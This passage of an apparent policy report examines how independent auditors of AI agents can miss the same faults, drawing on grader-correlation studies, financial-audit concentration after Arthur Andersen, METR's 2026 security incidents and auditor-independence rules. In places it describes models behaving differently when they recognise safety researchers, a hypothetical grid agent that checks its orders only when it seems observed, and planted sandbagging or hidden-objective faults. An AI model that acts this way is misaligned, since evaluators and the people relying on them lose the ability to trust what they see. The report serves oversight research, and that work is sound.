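Later results on newer models suggest that question difficulty doesn't fully explain why models fail together. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated each question's difficulty from the models outside the pair they were comparing, and still found pairs that failed together more often than difficulty would explain, including some whose models came from different companies. The more a grader's failures overlapped with another model's, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers. The rank correlation was about 0.5, though from only three graders.

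Eckhardt and Lee had shown that differences in difficulty are enough to make checkers fail together. A fault that gets past two graders does the same damage whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters when the operator chooses a remedy. If only language models find a fault hard to see, a human reader may catch it. If people find it hard too, the operator needs another kind of check, such as a physical interlock.

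### Two auditors who both use model graders

The closest evidence on graders comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 short reasoning items from each of three collections, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main collection, where a grader had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation φ (phi) between two graders' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that k graders are worth:

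effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Adding more graders of this kind can't raise the result above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The whole panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Using graders from different companies helped little, and the three pairs with the most similar errors each paired graders from different companies. Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, and this explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on this collection.

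If the operator's two auditors rely on graders like these, their misses may be correlated to a similar degree. If each auditor misses a fault with probability q and the correlation between their misses is φ, both miss it with probability q² + φq(1 − q). For q = 0.2 and φ = 0.39, that is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

The 0.39 figure is only a proxy, because it comes from pairs of sentences, while auditors grade long records of an agent's actions. Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for open-ended work, but correlated errors don't seem limited to one kind of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters.

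Suppose the two auditors write their own scenarios and run them separately. In both sets of tests, the agent issues a switching order that looks routine but would energise a line with a crew on it. Both auditors' graders mark the transcripts as acceptable because neither grader has learned what makes the order dangerous. Both auditors then report that the agent passed, even though their tests triggered the fault.

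Agreement among the graders is a poor reason to skip human review. In Kohli's main experiment, all nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An auditor can check for this by having a specialist read a small random sample of the transcripts that every grader approved. If 9.1% of the approvals were wrong, a sample of 32 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

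When graders disagree, a majority vote can discard the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. On a grid, it makes sense to send a transcript to a person whenever any grader objects, even though this produces more false alarms to review.

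### When the model recognises who is asking

Evaluators also test the same model, and its behaviour may depend on who seems to be using it. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce published *user awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude models with 280 user identities. These came in four groups of 70: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans. The researchers put the identities where Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code would normally hold them, such as in an email address and a memory file.

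Each identity came with the same tasks, about 100 items for each. Claude had to choose an action in an ethical dilemma and say how confident it was that it would act that way. It also estimated how likely it was to solve difficult problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline harmful requests. Its responses should not depend on the user's name in any of these tasks.

The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour and 1.5 points less confident about solving the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10, and it used explicit reasoning in the dilemmas 4 percentage points more often. The shifts were much larger for some people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points and the share of trials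 in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. Well-known safety researchers made up only 23 of the 280 identities, but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect.

Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, significantly in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, safety researchers again filled eight of the top ten places, but Askell came 45th. An evaluator therefore can't draw up one list of names to avoid and use it for every model.

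The effect is also hard to spot in the reasoning that models write out before answering. In the main experiment, models mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials. Some older models mentioned it often (GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases), but the latest GPT and Claude models almost never did. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

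These results show that current models can react to a recognised person without mentioning it, but not that any model hides dangerous behaviour from evaluators. Zhong and colleagues scaled up the four tasks where a pilot had found an effect, so four tasks picked at random would probably have shown less. They dropped a task that is important for auditing, in which the model judged whether transcripts showed cheating, because the pilot found no effect there.

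A stronger version of the same tendency could mislead several honest evaluators at once. Suppose the grid agent double-checks its orders when the user seems to be a safety researcher but skips the check for a night-shift engineer. Each evaluator would see a careful agent, whatever tests the evaluator ran, and would accurately report that. Each evaluator's chance of missing the fault would be close to 1, so hiring more would hardly help.

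Sharing a test method can also lead separate evaluators to miss the same fault. Evaluators sometimes write part of a model's earlier output and watch how the model continues. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.5 about such passages, the model recognised 9–35% of those that went against its preferences as not its own, and it never wrongly flagged a genuine one. Evaluators who all depend on this method may see behaviour that differs from what ordinary users get.

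Zhong and colleagues' design suggests a partial remedy, which is to repeat the same tests with only the user's identity changed and compare the results. Many evaluations use invented people and companies, so the operator could ask for some runs under its own engineers' accounts. Chiodo goes further and wants auditors to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling real interactions does not help to anticipate problems. That objection is serious on a grid, where the first bad order could kill someone. The operator could address it by letting the agent propose schedules from live data for some months while people continue to give the orders.

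### Planting faults to measure the overlap

The operator doesn't have to guess how much its evaluators overlap. Someone independent of both could train known faults into copies of the agent, hand the same copies to each evaluator without saying what is wrong with them, and record which faults each one finds. Suppose there are ten faults, with these results:

| | B finds the fault | B misses the fault |
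|---|---|---|
| **A finds the fault** | 6 | 1 |
| **A misses the fault** | 1 | 2 |

Each evaluator finds seven of the ten faults and misses three, and both miss the same two. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the faults, or about one in ten. The correlation between their misses is (0.2 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.52, so by Kohli's formula the pair is equivalent to about 1.3 independent evaluators.

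Planted faults are useful because the operator knows how many there are. With natural faults, the operator might borrow a method biologists use to count fish, in which they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Evaluator A found seven faults, B found seven, and six were the same, so the estimated total is 7 × 7 / 6, or about 8.2. Between them they found eight. By this estimate almost none are left, but two remain. The estimate is too low because the method assumes the evaluators find faults independently, and the more their blind spots coincide, the more complete their work appears.

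However, ten faults are too few to settle the matter. Two evaluators who each missed three of the ten at random would share two or more misses 18% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true joint miss rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 100 faults and the same proportions, this much overlap would occur by chance less than once in a million tries.

AuditBench has enough runs to show how much it helps when investigators use different methods, at least for the two behaviours on which Petri and plain conversation differed so much. Averaged over those two behaviours, investigators missed the fault 39% of the time with Petri and 40% without it, so the two methods look equally good. The table gives the chance that two investigators both miss the fault, assuming that separate runs on the same behaviour succeed or fail independently.

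| Two investigators | Gives way to users | Withholds information over animals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use conversation only | 54% | 0.4% | 27% |
| Both use Petri | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| One of each | 26% | 3% | 14.5% |

Pairing different methods roughly halves how often both evaluators miss the fault, compared with using conversation twice. It barely improves on using Petri twice, because the two faults were about equally hard to find with Petri, so its misses were close to independent. Most pairs of behaviours would probably show a smaller contrast, since Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two because the results differed so much.

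Researchers have also run blind games with human teams, but these provide little evidence about how much different teams' findings overlap. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in one earlier game, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model. Because there was only one fault to find, the result does not show whether different teams would find different faults. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team could not reliably distinguish models that concealed their abilities from harmless ones.

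How a fault is planted affects how easily evaluators find it. In AuditBench, the investigators' average success rate was 51% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the milder training against confessing, but 22% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On those harder models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than plain conversation. The overlap in what evaluators miss on easy faults may therefore be a bad guide to the overlap on hard ones, so the operator should have faults planted in several ways and report the results for each separately.

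Who chooses the planted faults also matters. Someone with the same threat model as the evaluators will plant faults the evaluators already look for, and the test will make them seem better than they are. For the grid, some of the faults should come from people who have never worked in AI evaluation, such as switching engineers who have investigated real accidents.

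## What happens when only a few auditors can do the work

An operator that wants evaluators with different blind spots can choose only from existing evaluators that have the developer's permission and time to take on the work. Financial auditing has relied on a few firms for decades. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the "Big Four", audit nearly all of the largest companies in the United States and Britain. There were five until 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find another auditor within months.

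### How to measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest firms' combined share, which depends on whether you count client companies or their sales. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) wrote for Congress after Andersen's collapse, put the Big Four's share at 78% of American public companies, or 99% when weighted by the companies' sales.

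The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) also takes account of how evenly firms divide the market. You square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Four firms with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give 5,200, because squaring gives the dominant firm more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index converts it into a number of equal firms, which is about 1.9 for that uneven market. GAO used a rule of thumb that a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Andersen's collapse raised the index for American auditing to 2,566, or 3.9 equal firms.

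Economists use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) mainly to judge whether firms could raise their prices. A client whose auditor has just closed more urgently needs to know how many other firms could take over before its current approval runs out. For a single point of failure, this substitutability matters more than market share or the HHI. Suppose four auditors with equal market shares divide a market by industry, and none can work in another's field. The HHI is 2,500, the same as if any of them could replace any other, but every client depends on one firm.

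The HHI could mislead in the same way about the six companies that signed the White House accord. If each hired a different auditor, the index would be about 1,670, below the 1,800 threshold, and the market would look fairly healthy even if no auditor had the access or staff to take over from another.

Substitutes also need spare capacity. Suppose N auditors of equal capacity are each busy for a fraction u of their time. If one closes, its work would fill a fraction u of one firm's time, and the others together have (N − 1)(1 − u) of one firm's time to spare. They can take on all the work only if u is at most (N − 1)/N, which is 75% for four auditors and 50% for two. If four auditors are each 90% busy and one closes, the other three can take on only a third of its work.

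Nobody can say in general how many auditors are enough. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of qualified auditors, partly because it makes a single point of failure less likely. They say the number needed depends on how many clients and audits there are, how broad and deep each audit is, and how many qualified people are available. Deeper audits take more staff time, so a pool that was large enough for shallow audits may become too small even if no auditor leaves.

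The electricity operator could find that few evaluators on a long list are able to do the work. Suppose it lists ten. Six have staff who can test an agent in a control room, and three of those have the developer's permission to examine the model. One of the three helped design the agent's safeguards, so it would be judging its own work. Another is fully booked until after the current approval expires. That leaves the operator with one substitute, which might also decline the job.

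Official lists of financial auditors also include many firms that do little of the work. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, counted 40 firms that audited at least one "public interest entity" (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) in 2024 (*Audit market and competition developments*, 2025). Only 16 of them did more than ten such audits, and only five audited a company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest listed companies. In the United States, the number of registered audit firms fell sharply after 2010. But Bourveau, Fluharty-Jaidee and colleagues found in *The Landscape of Auditing in U.S. Capital Markets* that most of the firms that left had done little work for public companies, so clients did not necessarily have fewer auditors to choose from.

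### The fall of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 Andersen was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, with worldwide revenues of over $9 billion. It audited about 2,400 American public companies, including Enron. According to GAO, a federal grand jury indicted the firm on 7 March 2002 for obstructing justice by destroying evidence about Enron's collapse. Clients, partners and staff left in large numbers. After a jury convicted it in June, Andersen agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August, less than six months after the indictment.

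GAO traced 1,085 clients that changed auditors between October 2001 and December 2002, a little under half of the total. Of these, 938 went to the Big Four and the other 147 went to 52 smaller firms.

| Client's total assets | Moved to the Big Four | Moved to another firm | Share that chose the Big Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $5 billion | 85 | 1 | 99% |
| $1–5 billion | 180 | 5 | 97% |
| $500 million–1 billion | 111 | 5 | 96% |
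| $100–500 million | 291 | 26 | 92% |
| Under $100 million | 271 | 110 | 71% |

Only one very large client, the telecoms company Global Crossing, went elsewhere, hiring Grant Thornton. Although all of these companies had been clients of the same firm in the same market, the small ones had dozens of realistic replacement auditors and the large ones had four.

The move went more smoothly than the capacity formula would suggest, because many of Andersen's partners and staff joined the firms that took on its clients. Some companies followed their old audit team to its new employer. This solved the availability problem but did less to prevent missed faults, since a company could end up with the same people checking its accounts at a different firm.

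Andersen's collapse forced its clients to change auditors, and researchers later studied the effects. In *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (2007), Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Murray Grein and Brian Rountree compared clients that followed their Andersen team with clients that made a clean break. They did not find that a clean break significantly improved the quality of the accounts. Another 2007 study, by Burch Kealey, Ho Young Lee and Michael Stein, found that the new auditors charged more to companies that had been with Andersen for longer, possibly because they thought those accounts riskier. It is hard to say how much the collapse itself cost, because Congress tightened the rules for auditors the year Andersen collapsed and fees rose for everyone.

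In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left. An auditor can lose its clients over an accusation long before anyone knows whether it will stand, and winning an appeal doesn't bring them back.

### Too few to fail

On 29 August 2005, three years after Andersen's collapse, the US Department of Justice announced that KPMG, another of the big audit firms, had admitted to designing and selling fraudulent tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in taxes. KPMG agreed to pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor. The government filed a criminal charge but deferred the prosecution, and later dropped the charge because KPMG had kept to the agreement.

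Officials said openly they had considered what convicting KPMG would do to innocent employees and the wider economy. KPMG had also cooperated and admitted wrongdoing, and its offence concerned tax advice, not audits, so the small number of firms may not have been the only reason for leniency. But a conviction could easily have left only three large firms. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) reports that each of the Big Four had more than a thousand public-company clients in 2006. If one of four equal firms disappears and the others split its work equally, each has a third more work, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, rises from 2,500 to 3,333.

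People often call this "too few to fail". An auditor that regulators cannot risk closing has less to fear from them, so a shortage of substitutes can weaken the auditor itself as well as leave nobody to replace it. The accreditation body proposed for frontier AI auditors could face the same problem. Its power to revoke an auditor's accreditation is a weak threat if using it would leave every developer without an auditor.

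All the obvious remedies have drawbacks. GAO considered proposals to cap the damages auditors pay and to punish only the partners or employees responsible for a failure. Either would make a single lawsuit or prosecution less likely to destroy a firm, but some of the academics and others GAO spoke to feared that auditors would then have less reason to do good work. Breaking up the big firms would create more substitutes but reduce the scale and specialist knowledge that large clients want. Joint audits, in which two firms sign together, would at least keep a second firm familiar with the client.

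Conflict-of-interest rules further reduce the number of available auditors. An auditor generally may not audit its own work, so a company may be unable to hire a firm as its auditor if it has already hired that firm as a consultant. GAO's 2003 report gives the hypothetical example of a multinational oil company that wants to change auditors. One Big Four firm is its current auditor, and a second runs its internal audit. A third serves only small companies in the oil industry and does not bid. That leaves one realistic candidate, which probably knows it has no competition. GAO thought it conceivable that other companies would have no realistic candidate.

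Industry specialisation makes this scenario fairly plausible. GAO found that in 48 of the 49 industries it examined, only one or two of the Big Four audited a quarter or more of the assets. In electric, gas and sanitary services, the grid operator's own sector, Deloitte was the only one. A dominant firm can also cause many companies to make the same error. GAO noted that one firm's reading of an accounting rule could become standard practice in an industry, and that every company the firm audited would be exposed if that reading were wrong.

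These conflict rules are still worth having, since an auditor that checks its own work may not want to find mistakes. Some of the companies GAO interviewed in the later study planned ahead by making sure at least one other firm stayed eligible. The electricity operator could do the same by barring one capable evaluator from any consulting work on the agent, so that it remains free to take over the audit.

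### What concentration does to quality

Two decades after Andersen's collapse, the Big Four are as dominant among large companies as they were then. In 2024 they did 87% of the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest 350 or so companies listed in London, and earned 98% of the fees, according to the FRC. Their individual shares of those fees give an HHI of about 2,400, close to that of four equal firms. All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor that year moved from one Big Four firm to another. In the United States, Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026) puts the Big Four's share of "large accelerated filers" (broadly, companies whose publicly held shares are worth at least $700 million) at about 90%.

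Smaller audit firms have gained ground among smaller clients, but this does little for a large company that needs a substitute auditor. The FRC's figures show that smaller firms' share of audits of British public interest entities rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024, although they earned only 9% of the fees. Bloomberg Law's *Big Four Firms Halve UK Clients Across 20 Years* (2026) reports that the Big Four have lost more than half of their UK-listed clients in 20 years, while the total value of those clients has more than doubled. Across all American public companies, the Big Four took 69% of audit fees in the 2025 financial year, a share that has barely moved in two decades, according to Ideagen's *Audit fee trends 2026* (2026).

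There is little evidence that concentration has made audits worse or more expensive. In 2003, GAO found no research linking mergers among the big accounting firms to changes in audit quality, and no evidence that the mergers had reduced price competition. Its 2008 study used a statistical model of fees and a survey of almost 600 companies. In the survey, 82% of large companies said they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, and about 60% thought competition was insufficient. But in GAO's model, factors other than concentration appeared to explain the rise in fees, and many people said quality had improved. GAO concluded that there was no compelling need for immediate action.

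Studies disagree about whether concentration in the audit market lowers audit quality. *Audit Market Concentration and Auditor Tolerance for Earnings Management* (Boone, Khurana and Raman, 2012) found that auditors in American cities with more concentrated audit markets were more tolerant of clients that adjusted their profits to meet targets. *Does a Lack of Choice Lead to Lower Quality?* (Newton, Wang and Wilkins, 2013) found that companies had to correct their accounts more often where auditors competed more. One explanation is that a company with many auditors to choose from can look for a lenient one.

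Jere Francis, Paul Michas and Scott Seavey offer a way to reconcile such results in *Does Audit Market Concentration Harm the Quality of Audited Earnings?* (2013), which covers 42 countries. They found that accounts were of higher quality where the Big Four together had a larger share of the market, but of lower quality where one or two of the four dominated the others. A few large firms of similar size may therefore be better than one dominant firm or many small ones.

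Large firms may also do better work than their likely substitutes. Inspectors from the American audit regulator found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, compared with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these rates don't represent the firms' work as a whole. The Big Four's rate was 26% two years earlier, so the gap may not be permanent. Still, a client that moves to a smaller firm to avoid an interruption may raise the chance that its auditor misses a fault.

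The studies that find no harm from concentration mostly cover years in which every large firm stayed open. They are good evidence about prices and quality in ordinary times, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if one of the four closed, because no large firm has closed since Andersen, and four others remained then to take its clients.

### The few evaluators with inside access

Several organisations outside the frontier AI companies now have access to models or information that the public cannot see, but the same few work with more than one company. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) drew on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies that have promised to hire an external auditor. The UK AI Security Institute has tested Anthropic and OpenAI models with the companies' cyber safeguards switched off. Apollo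 Research, a company that tests models for deception, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested unreleased models for both companies in earlier years.

Another evaluator, the Israeli company Irregular, operated the test environments involved in incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026, and in a third incident during an outside evaluation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. This doesn't establish that Irregular was to blame for any of them, but it does mean that a mistake in one company's test environments could affect several developers, much as a mistaken accounting rule could affect every client of a dominant auditor.

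Market shares are hard to calculate here. METR takes no payment from AI companies, so it has no share of fees, and counting published evaluations would give equal weight to a short test and a long investigation. It is easier to judge whether another organisation could replace METR, because METR's list of publications shows the work that organisation would have to take over. Between March and November 2026, METR reviewed parts of several Anthropic risk reports, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

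Some of this work depended on one or two people. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring, and one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, but one resignation or long illness could have cancelled either. An evaluator can stay in operation and still lose the only person who knows how to do a particular job.

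Money is becoming less of a constraint, at least for METR. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), it had reported about $17 million from a single collaborative fund. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds tests of its abilities, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 in *Support us*. These commitments and grants may cover more than one year, so they can't be read as annual budgets.

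AI evaluators are also small compared with accounting firms. Grant Thornton, the fifth-largest accounting firm in the United States in 2002, had US revenues of $400 million and nearly 2,400 staff and partners, and most large companies considered firms of that size too small to audit them. A skilled team of ten may learn more about an AI model than a thousand accountants could, but an evaluator that suddenly had to serve three more developers would need more such people, and would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

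If METR closed, its work for at least four developers would stop at about the same time. Another evaluator would need a contract with each developer, a secure place to keep their information, and staff able to understand systems they had never seen. Andersen's clients were in a better position when it collapsed, because their accounts followed rules that every large firm already knew. American law also required public companies to have an auditor, so they had to replace it. The White House accord is voluntary, so a developer that lost its evaluator shortly before a launch could go ahead without one, and would be under commercial pressure to do so.

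If METR lost access to one developer, the damage to the field would be smaller, because METR could keep working with the others, but it could be worse for that developer's customers. The developer would decide whether to admit a replacement, and might prefer a less demanding one. In that case, customers who had relied on METR's findings would have a new evaluator but less scrutiny of the developer.

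METR's staff, like Andersen's, might move to another organisation and continue their work there. That would help only if the new employer were another evaluator and the developers gave the staff access again. If the staff joined AI companies instead, the developers would gain safety researchers, but fewer people would be left to check their work from outside.

### Several companies' secrets in one place

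An evaluator that serves several developers also becomes an attractive target for theft. METR (2026) sorts the data it handles into four classes, from least to most sensitive. The first is published material, and the second is unpublished results from publicly available models. The third covers results from private models, reasoning that developers hide from ordinary users, and the keys that give access to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards. The fourth covers business secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

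METR uses internal barriers to keep most of its researchers from seeing the two sensitive classes. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with the most restricted information limited to small groups inside the organisation. Two incidents in 2026 tested these precautions.

In March a researcher with no access to sensitive data ran AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write the control panel, and a flaw in the code silently switched off the login check, leaving the panel open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the panel and asked one of the agents to reveal its key to a developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

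METR took so long to notice partly because its normal work looks suspicious. Large evaluations use huge numbers of model queries and often produce odd error messages, so another surge did not stand out. METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that key. Free access from developers helps an evaluator stay independent of their payments, but it also meant that METR received no bill that could have alerted it to the surge.

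The second incident came closer to exposing the secrets of METR's partners. In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally left one of its databases accessible through a public website for viewing test transcripts. The database should have held only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones.

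An independent security researcher found the flaw and told METR, which closed the route and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same route in passing. METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw or read anything non-public, and it believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. But the barrier between sensitive and ordinary data had already failed when the attackers arrived. METR had taken the faulty service offline after the warning, then put it back online a few days later without noticing the problem.

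The attack also interrupted METR's work, because METR shut down nearly all of its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. This was sensible, but it meant that an attack on one evaluator could delay work for several developers even though the attackers stole none of their secrets. If the grid operator's approval had been about to expire that week, the operator would have needed another evaluator or an extension.

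METR deserves credit for publishing these details, which few organisations would have volunteered. It has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of keys. Better security makes a breach at any one evaluator less likely, but a breach would still affect just as many developers.

Using more evaluators can lower or raise the risk of leaks, depending on how the work is divided. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. If one evaluator serves four developers, there is a 5% chance that all four lose secrets at once. If each developer has its own evaluator, the chance of all four losing secrets in the same year falls to about one in 160,000, while each developer still runs a 5% risk. But if each developer also gives the same secrets to a second evaluator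 as a backup, its risk rises to 9.75%.

A developer can reduce the burden of keeping a backup evaluator by sharing the most sensitive material only if the backup has to take over. The contract, vetted staff and secure system could be ready in advance. The backup would still start more slowly than an evaluator that already knew the model. An occasional small assignment, such as repeating one of the first evaluator's tests, would shorten the delay and show whether the access arrangements work before anyone depends on them.

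## How to tell whether an auditor is independent

A backup evaluator is of little use to the electricity operator if it would keep quiet about a fault the developer doesn't want to hear about. Independence is freedom from financial, personal or political ties that could bias an auditor's findings. The operator can look for these ties, though nobody can observe independence directly, because a biased approval looks like an honest one. An auditor without such ties may still be bad at finding faults.

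### Nine ties to look for

| Tie | Test | What the operator can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Does the developer choose the auditor, and can it dismiss it? | The contract, and the names of any other auditors the developer approached |
| Payment | Does the developer pay, and could the fee depend on the findings? | The fee terms, including bonuses and follow-on work |
| Share of income | Does one client supply more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's income? | Accounts for the firm and for the office that does the work |
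| Equity | Does anyone on the team, or a close relative, own shares in the developer or a competitor? | Signed declarations |
| Other services | Does the auditor also sell the developer advice, or earn money from its products? | A list of all recent contracts |
| Staff moves | Has anyone on the team recently worked for the developer, or discussed a job there? | Employment histories, updated until the report comes out |
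| Personal ties | Would a reasonable outsider trust the report less after learning who knows whom? | Declarations that someone outside the team has reviewed |
| Publication | Can the developer delay, edit or block the report? | The publication clause, and a list of the changes the developer requested |
| Continued access | Could the developer shut the auditor out because it disliked the findings? | The terms on which access ends |

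A tie between one tester and the developer is fairly easy to deal with. If the tester owns shares in the developer, the auditor can assign someone else. Ties created by appointment, payment and access are harder to fix because they affect everyone at the auditor, including people who have never met anyone from the developer.

Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. Britain's ethical standard for auditors uses 10% for listed companies and 15% for most others. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get 16.7% of its income from each client. It would need seven equal clients to get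 below 15%, and ten to reach 10%.

The auditor could also look for work outside frontier AI. If that brought in 40% of its income, the six developers could supply 10% each. But consulting work may create new conflicts of interest, and taking on more developers makes the auditor a bigger single point of failure.

A firm can pass the income test and still depend on a client. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, roughly half of it for non-audit work. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was far more important to the Houston partners who ran the audit. So the operator should also ask what share of the auditing office's income comes from the client.

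An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission to see unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues warn that this can implicitly pressure assessors to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. The operator could adapt the income test by asking how much of an evaluator's work would stop if one developer denied it access. An evaluator that divided its time equally among four developers would lose a quarter of its work.

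Strict rules on shares and past jobs would exclude many of the people best able to do audits. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own them if they disclosed it. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. If a long period would leave too few experts, someone who recently worked for the developer could do a narrow technical job on the audit without leading it. The lead auditor would sign the findings, which should make it harder for the former employee to run the audit unofficially.

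### What AEF-1 requires

Eight evaluation organisations, including METR, Transluce and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum requirements for an independent evaluation of an AI system, many of which concern evaluators' working conditions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and how they present the results.

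Other conditions cover several of the ties in the table. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and payment must not depend on the results. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. People should not help evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their report so readers can see which conditions they met.

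*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several of the checklist's gaps. One question on the checklist is whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or who is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually consider a longer period, and PNAS counts interests from the previous 48 months.

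Bak-Coleman points to METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". The evidence comes from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have been open about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them.

The rule against control also covers only the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking the rule. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue the work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a competitor's influence would be more likely to cause false alarms than missed faults.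 American heart specialists have a sensible rule for such cases, which lets a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

A few more questions would close these gaps fairly easily. But AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure, and disclosure doesn't remove the pressure on an auditor that the developer chose and could replace. The best evidence on the effect of removing that pressure comes from Indian factories.

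### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

In the state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must have an environmental audit every year. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement known as auditee-pays. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In their two-year experiment, they randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

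Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

The old system was corrupt. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, while repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, compared with plants still under the old system. The worst polluters made most of the cuts.

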